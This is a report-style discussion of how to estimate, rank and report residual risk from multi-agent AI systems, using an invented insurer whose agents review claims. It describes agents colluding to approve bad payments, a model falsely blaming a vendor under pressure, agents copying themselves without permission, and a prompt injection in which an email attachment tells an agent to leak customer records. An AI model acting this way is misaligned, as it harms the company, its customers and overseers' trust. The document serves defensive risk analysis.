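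To show that fewer than one bad claim in 10,000 gets through, the insurer would need to test about 30,000 planted claims without a single miss, which is as many bad claims as it gets in 30 years. If one got through, the upper bound on the miss rate would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of planted claims, and the insurer would need roughly 47,000 of them to show the same thing.

A low failure rate can also mean many failures if the system takes many actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that at a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

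### When 30,000 runs count as 100

The formula assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of the same case are rarely independent. Suppose the insurer reaches 30,000 trials by running 100 planted claims 300 times each. If the agents always treat a given claim the same way, the insurer has effectively run only 100 trials, and seeing no failures gives a bound of 3% instead of 0.01%.

If the agents' behavior varies somewhat between runs of the same claim, the formula for effective votes gives a rough correction. With a correlation of 0.5 between those runs, 300 runs count as 300/(1 + 299 × 0.5), or about two. The whole test then counts as about 200 independent trials, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. The insurer can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every run has the same outcome. Without other data on the correlation, the insurer should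 count distinct claims, not runs.

Different claims can also be too similar. If one program generates all the planted claims from a few templates, they may share features that make them easy to spot. The effective number of claims is then closer to the number of templates.

### Tests that make failure likely

When failures are rare, a few well-chosen cases can be worth more than thousands of ordinary ones. Kaur measures a test by how much a clean result should change the odds that the system is unsafe. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial reveals a failure if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if its risk is acceptable. A clean result in n independent trials multiplies the odds by

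((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

Suppose an ordinary trial reveals a failure 0.1% of the time in an unsafe system and 0.05% of the time in an acceptable one. If 520 trials reveal no failures, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. If a stress test reveals a failure 90% of the time in an unsafe system and 10% of the time in an acceptable one, a single clean result divides those odds by nine. The ordinary test would need about 4,400 clean trials to do the same. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and real ones are hard to know.

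The stress test is useful only because safe and unsafe systems fail it at different rates. If they failed equally often, the result would not be evidence either way. Ordinary trials can also provide strong evidence. If an unsafe system fails in 1% of trials and a safe one in 0.5%, 520 trials without a failure divide the odds that the system is unsafe by almost 14.

For R2, the insurer could process thousands of ordinary claims and see few claimants who deal with all three paying agents. A better test uses 20 scripted claimants who each file a claim, complain and remain unhappy. If no software adds up the payments, this test should reveal the gap very quickly.

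A stress test doesn't reveal how often the failure will happen in operation. For that, the analyst has to multiply the failure rate under the special condition by the frequency of the condition:

yearly failures = yearly cases with the condition × share of those cases that fail.

Testing can supply the second number. The first has to come from records or from people who know the business.

### A repair needs a new search

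Ma and colleagues tried to repair all five of their simulated workflows. One agent diagnosed a failure from the record, another changed the workflow's code, and a third reviewed the change. They then ran each repaired workflow 20 times on GPT-5.6 Sol with new cases and had the auditing agent search the records again.

| Workflow | Repair | Runs with the original failure | Further findings |
|---|---|---|---|
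| Credits for a customer | Software checks the customer's total before any agent pays | 0 of 20 | 9 |
| Incident review | An independent check of the evidence precedes the official finding | 0 of 20 | 8 |
| Discount | A stricter check of the approval status precedes the email | 3 of 20 | 12 |
| Question to a specialist | The requester's identity and permitted fields go with the question | 0 of 20 | 1 |
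| Contract review | Nobody can sign without a legal review of that contract | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The original failure recurred in three of the 100 runs, but this figure is less informative than it seems because it averages five different failures with 20 runs each. By the exact formula, no recurrences in 20 runs is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 13.9%. Ma and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which extends to 16.1%.

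The strength of a clean retest as evidence for a repair also depends on how often the model failed before the repair. In the credits workflow, GPT-5.6 Sol had exceeded the cap in two of six earlier runs. Twenty clean runs would be very unlikely if the failure rate were still near a third, so the repair almost certainly helped. The repair's effect is less clear in the incident review, because a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had never falsely blamed the vendor in 12 runs under the vice-president's pressure without any repair. The clean retest may therefore be due more to the choice of model than to the repair.

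All 20 contracts in the retest were defective, and the system correctly escalated every one. A repair that blocked all contracts would have got the same score. A tester would have to include good contracts to find out whether the repaired system still approves them.

Ma and colleagues judged 28 further findings to be real problems, of which half were related risks and half were operational failures. In one operational failure, which the researchers later fixed, an evidence check blocked a well-supported conclusion before the report was complete. They don't show that the repairs caused the other problems, many of which may have existed before the repairs.

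Either way, a retest for the original failure would have missed them. After a repair, the analyst should repeat the old test and also search the system again without a fixed target. After adding a shared ledger, for example, the insurer should check what agents do when the ledger rejects a payment.

### Putting agents, inputs and the voting rule together

A test of the whole system may be too small to give a useful failure rate, while tests of its agents supply much more data. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, offer a way to calculate a range for the system from ranges for its parts. For a vote among three agents, it works as follows:

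1. Divide the inputs into types that differ in difficulty. For each agent and type, use the test results to set a low and a high estimate of the failure rate.
2. Choose a beta factor γ for the best agent, meaning the fraction of its failures that all three agents share.
3. Treat the remaining failures as independent, and calculate the chance Φ that at least two agents fail.
4. Allow for a chance V that the voting software itself fails. The system's failure rate for that type of input is V + (1 − V)Φ.
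5. Average the results over the types, weighted by how often each is expected to arrive.

Calculating this with the low estimates and then with the high ones gives the range. The rate can't fall below V, however many agents vote.

Tunctürk and colleagues tried the method on a system that reads pages from the European Chemicals Agency and lists a substance's official hazard statements. Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times. The vote kept each statement that a majority reported.

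| Configuration | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three agents | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, from its actual results | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote protected the system against its weakest model but was not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. If the voting software failed 5% of the time, the calculated range would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

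Raising the shared-cause fraction γ from 0 to 1 moved the top of the range by only about one percentage point, because the best model hardly ever failed. A shared cause matters much more for the insurer, because its reviewers each miss 10% of bad claims.

The vote failed once, in a way the calculation had left out. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree, and one of them had omitted a statement. A tester should therefore include runs in which one voter is unavailable.

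These ranges are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if ten runs on one substance were ten separate trials. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. When they counted substances instead of runs, GPT-5-mini's range widened to 0.4–33.5% and the vote's to 4.8–40.7%. These ranges overlap too much for the experiment to show which is more reliable.

They conclude that using more agents makes a reliability claim easier to defend but doesn't necessarily make the system more reliable. The first part seems doubtful, since the claim is defensible mostly because of the careful calculation, which a company could also do for a single agent.

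### Which inputs will arrive

The last step of the calculation requires the system's operational profile, which is the mix of inputs it will receive. A change in this mix can greatly change the system's failure rate, even if no agent changes.

Suppose 10% of the insurer's planted claims concern storms. The vote passes 23% of these and 3% of the others, which gives the same total as before, 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 5.0%. In a year when storms account for 30% of bad claims, the total rises to 0.3 × 23% + 0.7 × 3% = 9.0%, so the vote passes 90 of every 1,000 bad claims instead of 50.

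Tunctürk and colleagues use past records to estimate a range for the share of inputs of each type. If m of M recorded inputs are of one type, the range is from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s). The assessor chooses s, and a larger s gives a wider, more cautious range, especially when there is little data. With s = 2, one storm claim in 10 recorded claims gives a range of 8% to 25%, while 10 in 100 give 10% to 12%. The range accounts for a small sample, but not for changes in the weather or the customers.

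In the chemical example, letting the share of easy inputs vary between 5% and 35% widened the vote's range from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty came from the agents, so testing them further would have helped more than collecting better usage data.

### When evidence expires

Test results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 report that changing the wording of a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. A company that edits prompts during testing therefore shouldn't add up clean runs from different versions.

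*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out two assumptions for using old records to predict how a changed system will behave. Everything apart from the declared change must stay the same, including the tools and the software that runs the model. The agents also must not know about the change beforehand, because one that knows about a stricter check may act differently before the check does anything.

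The insurer could adopt these rules:

| Change | Evidence that expires | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, prompt or tool for any agent | Failure rates for that agent and the whole system | Rerun the planted claims and the relevant fault tests |
| A different mix of claims | The overall failure rate | Recalculate it from the rates for each type, and test any new type |
| Less human supervision | Rates measured under the old supervision | Return to a limited release |
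| A new model for the monitor or the test's judge | Its catch rate and false-alert rate | Compare it again with human judgements |
| A repair | Rates for the failure it addresses, and the claim that no others are known | Retest and search again |

The first rule fails if nobody announces the change, as when a provider updates a model without changing its name. The insurer can run the same 100 planted claims every week and look for a shift in the results. If a reviewer's misses rise from about 10 to 20, the change will probably be noticeable, but 100 claims are too few to reliably reveal a new failure that affects one in 1,000. Every result should therefore also have an expiry date, even if nothing seems to have changed.

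### Judgement where no test reaches

Tests can't provide some of the necessary numbers. The insurer can test the system on an invoice with an unfamiliar layout, but that won't show how many repairers will adopt the layout next year.

It helps to ask experts only for the number that testing can't supply. Suppose the insurer plants 20 bad claims with the new layout, and all 20 pass the reviewers and the monitor. By the same formula as before, at least 86% of such claims should get through. Three people who deal with repairers then estimate how many bad claims a year will have this layout. Their best guess is six, with a range of two to 20. If nearly all get through, R3 costs about $30,000 a year, or between $10,000 and $100,000 across the experts' range. These figures are invented, but in a real analysis the share that gets through would likewise come from a test and the number of claims from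 expert opinion.

The experts should write down their answers before discussing them, since people anchor on the first figure they hear. The insurer can check the experts' judgement by asking them to predict a test's results before it runs. An expert who expected almost no planted claims to get past all three reviewers, when 20 did, should probably give wider ranges in future.

For each judgement, the record should contain:

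- the exact question, with its units and period;
- who answered, and what experience or data they relied on;
- each person's range, including any disagreement;
- the reasons for the lowest and highest figures;
- what observation would change the answer, and when somebody will review it.

Applying test results to real operation also takes judgement. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report suggests multiplying a failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor when the simulation matches the deployment less closely. If the simulation produced no failures, the analyst should multiply the upper bound on the failure rate, because the observed rate would stay at zero. With 300 clean trials, the upper bound is about 1%, so with a factor of three the insurer would plan for a rate of up to 3%. The analyst should also record the factor and the reason for choosing it.

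For R4, even a range may be hard to justify. The insurer found no copying on its planted claims, but nobody there has relevant experience of agents colluding under pressure. If no range can be justified, the record should list the likelihood as unknown and the possible loss separately. Anyone who later saw an unsupported guess of 1% in a spreadsheet would think it was based on evidence.

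## Ranking the risks that remain

The insurer can't treat all four of its risks at once, so it has to rank them. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues covers how to find and analyse risks but not how to prioritise them. Several ranking methods are in common use, and they put the insurer's risks in different orders.

Every figure in this table is an assumption about the invented company.

| Risk | Assumed size | Assumed yearly loss | Assumed range | Assumed loss from one event |
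|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: everyday claims that reviewers misjudge together | 38 wrong payments a year of $5,000 each | $190,000 | $125,000 to $275,000 | $5,000 |
| R2: payments that jointly exceed the cap | 200 breaches a year, averaging $800 over the cap | $160,000 | $120,000 to $240,000 | $800 |
| R3: a template that every agent misreads | 400 wrong payments of $5,000 in one day, once in 20 years | $100,000 | $50,000 to $200,000 | $2 million |
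| R4: agents coordinating to approve payments | One event, between once in 10 and once in 1,000 years | No single figure | $5,000 to $500,000 | $5 million |

R1's 38 payments are those that get past the vote, the monitor and the staff. In the test of the vote, 25 of 500 planted claims won, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 7%, and R1's range allows for that uncertainty. The average breach in R2 is small because the paying agents usually pay less than their $5,000 limit.

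R3 is now larger than the six scattered claims a year the insurer's experts expected. After a hailstorm, hundreds of uninsured owners could buy a policy, and one repair chain could send 400 of their invoices on the same day in the misread layout. Payments on those invoices are not part of R1, because the planted claims behind R1 didn't include that layout. The scattered claims would add about $30,000 a year and leave R3 in third place.

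R4's $5 million is the cost of a full year of bad claims if none are stopped. The insurer has no evidence on how often that might happen, so its range is deliberately wide.

R1 has a larger yearly loss than R2 or R3, according to the best estimates. R4 has the largest loss from a single event, but its yearly loss could be the smallest or the largest of the four.

### Matrices and multiplied scores

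A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and impact on the other, and each cell has a rating such as "low" or "high". Khoo and colleagues recommend a five-point scale for each, with a cut-off on both. In their imaginary example, a company's research agent has 38 possible risks. The company sets aside any that score below 3 for impact or below 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 that need controls.

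The same cut-offs would be dangerous for the insurer. R4 might score 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, and the company would then give it no controls. R1 could also get no controls if somebody rated the impact of one $5,000 payment instead of a year's worth.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples of this, based on a US military standard and two fuel-leak hazards.

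Rating likelihood and severity in bands can rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one. Suppose "medium" likelihood starts at a 10% chance per year and "medium" severity runs from $100,000 to $1 million. A $900,000 loss with a 9% annual chance rates low for likelihood and medium for severity. A $110,000 loss with an 11% annual chance rates medium for both, so it ranks higher, even though its expected loss is $12,100 a year and the other's is $81,000.

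Cox found that a risk matrix can lead to worse-than-random decisions when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The insurer's risks follow this pattern, and many other companies' risks probably do too.

Coarse ratings can also hide progress. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) rated the risk of an attack on an assistant agent that reads a small company's customer emails. A malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment, telling the agent to send out other customers' records. The risk was "Very High". Running the agent's commands in an isolated environment without network access blocked one route for leaking data, but the agent could still use email or an image link that the chat program loads automatically. The rating stayed at "Very High" and fell to "Moderate" only with two more controls, a list of permitted email recipients and a filter on outgoing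 links.

The unchanged rating was reasonable because an attacker needs only one open route. But a manager who judged each control by its effect on the rating would have seen no benefit from the first control, even though the final result depended on it.

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices, arguing that they promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Van hamme and colleagues chose coarse scales to limit the subjectivity of expert judgement, and they record a rating for each step of an attack so that others can check it. These are good reasons to use a matrix in a first meeting, when nobody has counted anything, but weaker reasons to keep using it after the insurer has counted its wrong payments.

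The risk priority number used in failure mode and effects analysis has similar faults. It is the product of three scores, each from 1 to 10. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) objects that these scores are only rankings, so they should not be multiplied as if they were quantities. A severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 4. Very different failures can also get the same number. A catastrophic failure with a severity of 10 and other scores of 2 and 3 gets 60, as does a trivial one with a severity of 2 and other scores of 10 and 3. Raising one score by a point adds 100 to the number if the other two scores are both 10, but only 1 if they are both 1.

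Some engineers now use action priority tables, which HBK's *Examining Risk Priority Numbers in FMEA* describes alongside the traditional risk priority number. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN Calculator*, a car-industry handbook adopted such a table so that low scores elsewhere could not cancel out a high severity score. The table avoids the problem caused by multiplying scores, but the team still has to judge what each score should be.

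### Which ranking for which decision

The remaining methods use quantities instead of scores. Expected yearly loss is the measure behind all the insurer's estimates so far. Worst plausible loss is the largest loss the organisation thinks it should prepare for, where the threshold might be at least a 1% chance in a given year. By that rule the insurer should prepare for R3, which has a 5% chance. R4's chance is between 0.1% and 10%, so the rule doesn't settle whether to include it, though a cautious company would.

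An analyst can also rank risks by how little is known about them. R4 comes first because the top of its range is 100 times the bottom. The ratio is four for R3 and about two for R1 and R2.

| Method | Decision it suits | First at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | What to discuss first, before anyone has data | Depends on the bands and on what counts as one event |
| Risk priority number | Which part of a design to examine first | Depends on the scores |
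| Expected yearly loss | How much to spend on prevention each year | R1, unless R4 is frequent |
| Worst plausible loss | How much money to hold in reserve, what to insure, and whether to run the system at all | R4 |
| How little is known | What to investigate | R4 |

A company that uses one method for all these decisions will get some of them wrong. For example, if the insurer held reserves equal to its expected loss, it would have far too little money to cover R3.

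### When a guess decides the order

The simplest way to handle R4 is to work out the frequencies at which its rank would change. A $5 million event costs more per year than R1 if it happens more often than about once in 26 years, and less than R3 if it happens less often than once in 50 years. To rank R4, the insurer therefore only needs to know whether its frequency is above, below or between those two values, but at present it doesn't know even that.

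The insurer should report R4's full range, $5,000 to $500,000 a year, because two defensible averages of it give R4 opposite ranks. The arithmetic mean is $252,500 a year, which ranks R4 first. The geometric mean of the frequencies, once in 10 years and once in 1,000 years, is once in 100 years, or $50,000 a year, which ranks R4 last.

The order of the other three risks is less certain than their best estimates suggest, because their ranges overlap. R2 would tie with R1 if the average breach were $950 over the cap instead of $800. The insurer can easily check the average against its payment record.

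Changing one input at a time, as in these examples, is called sensitivity analysis. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to controls. The paper scores a path to failure by multiplying five factors, including the frequency and severity of an attack, and dividing the product by K, the factor by which controls reduce the chance of catastrophe. For a simulated warehouse robot, controls lowered that chance from about 77% to 51%, so K was about 1.5.

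They then weakened one control at a time. The robot's score rose most when they weakened response or detection, while a simulated banking agent's score rose most when they weakened detection. When they varied the inputs at random, the scores spread out, but the robot remained the riskier of the two. A ranking is more trustworthy when it holds up this way, but the insurer can't get such a result for R4. Karim and colleagues also treat the five factors as independent and don't yet cover the overlapping controls of a multi-agent system, so the insurer could not simply adopt their formula.

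### What another test would be worth

R4 is the most uncertain risk, but testing it is worth the money only if the result could change a decision.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a safeguard costing $80,000 a year would prevent R4 completely. The managers think there is a 10% chance that R4 occurs once every 10 years and a 90% chance that it occurs once every 1,000 years.

1. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 0.1 × $500,000 + 0.9 × $5,000 = $54,500 a year. That is less than $80,000, so the insurer doesn't buy it.
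2. A perfect test would lead the insurer to buy the safeguard only if R4 is frequent. The expected cost would be 0.1 × $80,000 + 0.9 × $5,000 = $12,500 a year.
3. The perfect test is therefore worth up to $42,000 for each year that its result remains valid.
4. If the test reveals a frequent R4 only 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm, it is worth 0.1 × 0.3 × ($500,000 − $80,000) = $12,600 a year.

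The insurer should hide the assessor's recommendation from the reviewers without waiting for a test. Doing so costs almost nothing and makes sense at either end of the range, so a test result couldn't change the decision.

The same reasoning helps the insurer choose between tests. For R1, it would learn more by planting claims that resemble the 20 shared misses than by timing its staff again. For R3, it would learn more by asking repair chains about new invoice layouts than by running more claims in the old layouts.

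### Harms to keep out of the average

A $5 million loss once in 1,000 years has the same expected loss as $5,000 every year. Treating the two as equal is acceptable for a company that can survive losing $5 million. If the insurer had only $3 million in reserve, R4 would bankrupt it, and later years without losses would not undo that.

Some harms also can't be reversed with money. The insurer's agents read medical reports, and nobody can make a leaked report private again. If an analyst assigns the leak a price and a small probability, it may rank below R2 in the table, and a manager could then accept the risk in exchange for savings elsewhere.

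A better approach is to turn such harms into conditions that every option must meet, and to rank only the options that meet them. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) applies this rule to the actions of a single agent. It uses risk scores to rank the permitted actions, but never to relax a hard constraint. For example, the insurer could bar any agent that makes payments from accessing medical reports, whatever the expected loss from a leak. A company can accept only a few such conditions, because each one excludes options regardless of their benefits.

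Averaging over many items causes a related problem, because an action can have a low average score even when one or two items account for most of its residual risk. *AURA* (2025), a method for scoring the risks of an agent's actions, therefore also measures how concentrated the risk is.

Losses with no known upper limit are even harder to average, because the result depends mostly on the largest event anyone thought to include. It may be possible to impose a limit. Reid and colleagues suggest capping cumulative spending to contain agents that copy themselves without permission. A similar cap on the agents that make payments would give the insurer a real maximum for R4 to replace the assumed $5 million.

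### One update that worsens all four

The insurer's agents share a base model, so one update could affect every risk in the table. A new version might approve doubtful claims more readily (R1), make more generous goodwill payments (R2), stop questioning odd dates (R3) and follow the assessor more closely (R4). Human employees would be unlikely to change in all these ways on the same day. Reid and colleagues point out that agents created from one specification can all repeat the same flaw, a problem that has no equivalent among independently minded employees.

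*Managing a Portfolio of Risks*, by Keisler and Linkov, criticises traditional methods that combine risks through simplified assumptions such as plain addition. Addition gives the right expected total whether or not the risks are linked, so R1, R2 and R3 together have an expected cost of $450,000 a year in either case. But the total doesn't show how often they occur in the same year.

Suppose each of the four risks has a 10% chance of an unusually bad year. If they are independent, all four have a bad year together once in 10,000 years. If half of each risk's bad years come from a cause that all four share, such as a faulty update, that happens about once in 20 years. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs much larger reserves.

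The register should therefore include "a faulty update to the base model" as a separate entry, linked to the four risks it affects. Otherwise each risk may have a sensible owner while nobody is responsible for testing updates.

### Comparing treatments

The order in which to treat risks depends on the cost of reducing each one as well as its size. NIST (2025) recommends that a company's register of cybersecurity risks list each risk's priority and the projected cost of responding to it. The analyst can then compare treatments by dividing the yearly loss each one removes by its yearly cost.

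The costs and effects below are again assumptions. R4 is left out because the benefit of reducing it could be almost anything.

| Treatment | Assumed yearly cost | Assumed loss removed each year | Removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling of 100 automatic payments a day on any one repairer's invoices | $10,000 | $75,000 of R3 | $7.50 |
| A shared ledger that refuses payments over the cap | $40,000 | $144,000 of R2 | $3.60 |
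| A non-model check of dates and outside records | $50,000 | $95,000 of R1 and $50,000 of R3 | $2.90 |
| Two more reviewers | $40,000 | $25,000 of R1 | $0.60 |

The ceiling limits R3 to 100 wrong payments instead of 400. The ledger removes 90% of R2 but misses claimants with two customer numbers. The non-model check stops half of the bad claims that win the vote and half of the R3 events. Two more reviewers would stop eight more bad claims at the vote, but the monitor and the staff would have caught about three of those anyway.

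R1 is the largest of the three risks that have a best estimate, but treating R3 gives the best value. Adding reviewers costs more than it saves.

*What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that buying treatments from the top of such a list until the money runs out fails to get the greatest reduction in risk when the treatments' effects are uncertain but correlated. It recommends choosing a whole portfolio instead. The insurer's treatments overlap in a simpler way. Once the ceiling is in place, the non-model check removes only $12,500 a year from R3 instead of $50,000, so the first three treatments together remove $326,500, although their separate figures add up to $364,000.

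A fixed budget is another reason to compare combinations. With $90,000 to spend, a manager working down the list would buy the ceiling and the ledger, find the check too expensive, and spend the last $40,000 on reviewers. That removes $244,000. The ledger and the check together also cost $90,000 but remove $289,000. With that combination, however, the insurer could lose $2 million in one day whenever the check fails. If it couldn't survive that loss, it should buy the ceiling first and accept a lower expected saving.

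Some controls, unlike overlapping ones, reduce a risk only when used together. In the email example from *MATRA*, each of the three controls would have left the attacker another way out if used alone. Only the combination reduced the rating, so an analyst who scored the controls separately would have recommended none of them.

### Treatments bring their own risks

If honest claimants mistype the damage date on the claim form in 1% of cases, the non-model check will produce about 990 mismatches a year. The monitor already raises more alerts than the staff can read. Unless the $50,000 pays for someone to read the mismatches, the check will either delay honest claims or take staff time away from the monitor's alerts and increase R1.

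All three paying agents now depend on the ledger. If it stops working, the insurer must either pay nobody or pay without a cap, and it should decide which before the first failure. The daily ceiling will delay honest claims after a storm, when people most need the money. It also does little against R4, because 1,000 bad claims spread over a year amount to only about four each working day. Adding reviewers also adds agents that could copy one another.

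Each treatment needs its own row in the table of controls and assumptions, and the analyst should subtract its harmful side effects from its benefits before comparing it with the others.

### Are numbers this uncertain worth having?

Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, argues for combining simple, fully quantitative models with managers' judgement, because qualitative rankings can be inconsistent with quantitative ones. The FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* recommends financial figures wherever feasible. This is unsurprising, since the institute promotes this kind of quantification, but the argument has merit. Two managers who believe there are 200 and 20 breaches of the cap can check the payment record, whereas two who rate the risk "high" and "medium" may not even disagree about the facts.

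The main objection is that a number looks more certain than it is. Karim and colleagues report their robot's residual risk as 2,563,283, but state that the scores are uncalibrated and useful only for comparison. People tend to copy the best estimate into the next document and omit the range. Past losses may also be a poor guide, because the models and the ways people exploit them change quickly.

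The objection is strongest for R4, where any single figure would be invented, and much weaker for R2. If a ledger costs $40,000 and prevents 90% of the excess, the insurer breaks even when R2 costs about $44,000 a year. That is little more than a quarter of the estimate and well below the bottom of its range, so the ledger would be worth buying even if the estimate were badly wrong. An uncertain estimate is good enough when every value in its range leads to the same decision, which the analyst can usually check in a few minutes.

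## Reporting residual risk to those who must accept it

The analyst at the invented insurer estimates that R1 costs $190,000 a year. The head of claims should decide whether the company accepts that loss, because the head of claims controls the budget for reducing the risk and answers for the loss, while the analyst has neither responsibility.

The head of claims needs one page with the likely loss, the cost of reducing it and the date the decision lapses. The staff who read alerts need to know which bad claims tend to get past both the reviewers and the monitor, and when they may stop a payment without asking. An auditor needs the planted claims, the counts and the software versions, in enough detail to repeat the calculation.

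Customers and partner organisations bear some of the risk without a say in accepting it. A claimant should know that agents assess claims and how to get a person to review the decision. A repair chain that sends invoices through its own agent needs to know which fields the insurer relies on and whom to call when something looks wrong. For each risk in their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues identify who can act on it, and a statement for partners should do the same. The statement should leave out the types of bad claim that the monitor misses, because publishing them would help people commit fraud.

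### A poor statement and a usable one

Suppose the entry for R1 reads "Low residual risk after three-way review." Nobody could show this to be wrong, because it doesn't state a loss amount or a time period. It fits both the original estimate of $28,000 and the current one of $190,000. "Three-way review" also suggests three independent checks, but the reviewers count as only 1.7 effective votes. The entry has no date either, so it can stay in the file long after the reviewers' model has changed.

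Here is a better statement. The names and dates are invented, like the figures.

| Part | Statement for R1 |
|---|---|
| What can happen, and to whom | The reviewers approve a claim that the company should refuse, and nobody stops the payment. The company loses the money. |
| How often, and how badly | About 38 payments of $5,000 a year, or $190,000. The plausible range is 25 to 55 payments, or $125,000 to $275,000. |
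| Controls counted, at measured strength | The vote stops 95% of bad claims. The monitor flags 48% of those that win the vote. Staff read 49% of the alerts. |
| Controls given no credit | The checks at handoffs, which test the format of a claim and not its truth |
| Assumptions | The company receives 1,000 bad claims a year. The planted claims are as hard to judge as real ones. Staff recognise every wrong payment whose alert they open. |
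| Evidence and date | 500 planted claims in September 2026, and a test of the monitor on the 25 that won the vote |
| Not examined | Honest claims that the agents refuse, new invoice layouts, and months with twice the usual claims |
| Accepted by, and until when | The head of claims, until 31 March 2027 |
| What reopens the decision | A new model, prompt or tool for the assessor, a reviewer or the monitor; a reviewer that misses 20 of the 100 weekly planted claims; more than 120 alerts in a month |

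The range comes mainly from the test of the vote. The monitor's 40% catch rate on shared misses rests on only 20 claims, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. But that would move the estimate only between 42 and 34 wrong payments, because staff read only half the alerts. The auditor needs this calculation, but the head of claims can do without it.

People who shorten a residual risk statement tend to cut the row on what nobody examined, because it contains no results. But a reader can't work out what was left unexamined from the other rows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after they ran into new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had not captured. If an organisation has tested its agents only on short tasks, that belongs in this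 row.

The end date also needs a consequence, or it will probably pass without anyone noticing. If nobody renews the acceptance of R1 by 31 March, the insurer could require a person to approve every payment until the acceptance is renewed.

### Words, frequencies and ranges

Khoo and colleagues rate likelihood on a five-point scale from "very likely" to "very rare", but people read such words very differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled that his colleagues had agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility" in a 1951 intelligence estimate. When he asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

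A table defining probability words is not enough to ensure that readers interpret them as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por, in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), gave volunteers sentences from the panel's reports, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. The volunteers' estimates were closer to 50% than the definitions allowed, even when they could look up the definitions. Their estimates were closer to the intended meaning when each sentence included the numbers next to the words.

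Counts are often easier to reason with than percentages. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) reports experiments in which participants were given problems much like the insurer's base-rate problem. They reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problems used percentages and 46% of the time when they used counts. Staff who read that "of 1,014 alerts a year, 24 are true" will expect mostly false alarms. They may not expect this if they read that the monitor "flags 80% of wrong payments and only 1% of good ones", even though that describes almost the same monitor.

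Managers sometimes leave out the range for fear of looking unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty affects the public's trust in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). Adding a numerical range lowered trust in a figure only slightly, while a vague remark that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. Participants read statistics such as unemployment figures and had no budget to defend, so a board might react differently. The statement should also define its range. R1's range covers plausible long-run averages, so the count in any single year could fall outside it by chance.

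### When nobody knows the frequency

R4, in which agents coordinate to approve payments, needs another kind of statement because the analyst can't defend a best estimate. It might read:

> The assessor and the reviewers could come to approve claims together, so that the vote no longer blocks any payments. If this lasted a year and nobody else stopped a payment, the company would lose about $5 million. The likelihood is unknown. For planning, the company assumes a range from once in 10 years to once in 1,000 years, which is not based on data. A test on 500 planted claims in September 2026 found no copying, but the agents had no backlog and no penalty for disagreeing, and nobody has tested them under pressure or over several months. The reviewers no longer see the assessor's recommendation before they vote. The board accepts this risk until 31 March 2027 because the company could survive the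 loss. It will reopen the decision if there is any sign that reviewers follow one another, or if any performance target rewards agreement.

The decision here moves up from the head of claims to the board because the board is accepting a loss, not a probability. If the company had only $3 million in reserve, the same statement would be a reason to stop.

The $5 million figure should stand until someone has checked whether the agents treat the weekly planted claims like any others. Somebody at the insurer may object that it is too high. If the agents do treat them alike, the planted claims would expose such an event within days, and at 1,000 bad claims a year, a week's worth costs only about $96,000. But the agents see the same 100 planted claims every week, and those claims put no pressure on anyone, so the agents may handle them differently.

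### Risk registers

A risk register lists an organisation's risks, usually with the controls and owner for each. *Controls for agentic systems* is part of a ready-made register of 46 risks from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. The register recommends controls for each risk at three levels. Teams must adopt the most basic controls as they stand, may adapt those at the second level, and should consider those at the third for high-risk systems.

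GovTech allows a row with no control when a risk is new and nobody knows an effective control for it. The team must then decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. This is a good rule, because people are otherwise tempted to fill the empty cell with a control that does very little. R4 could have such a row.

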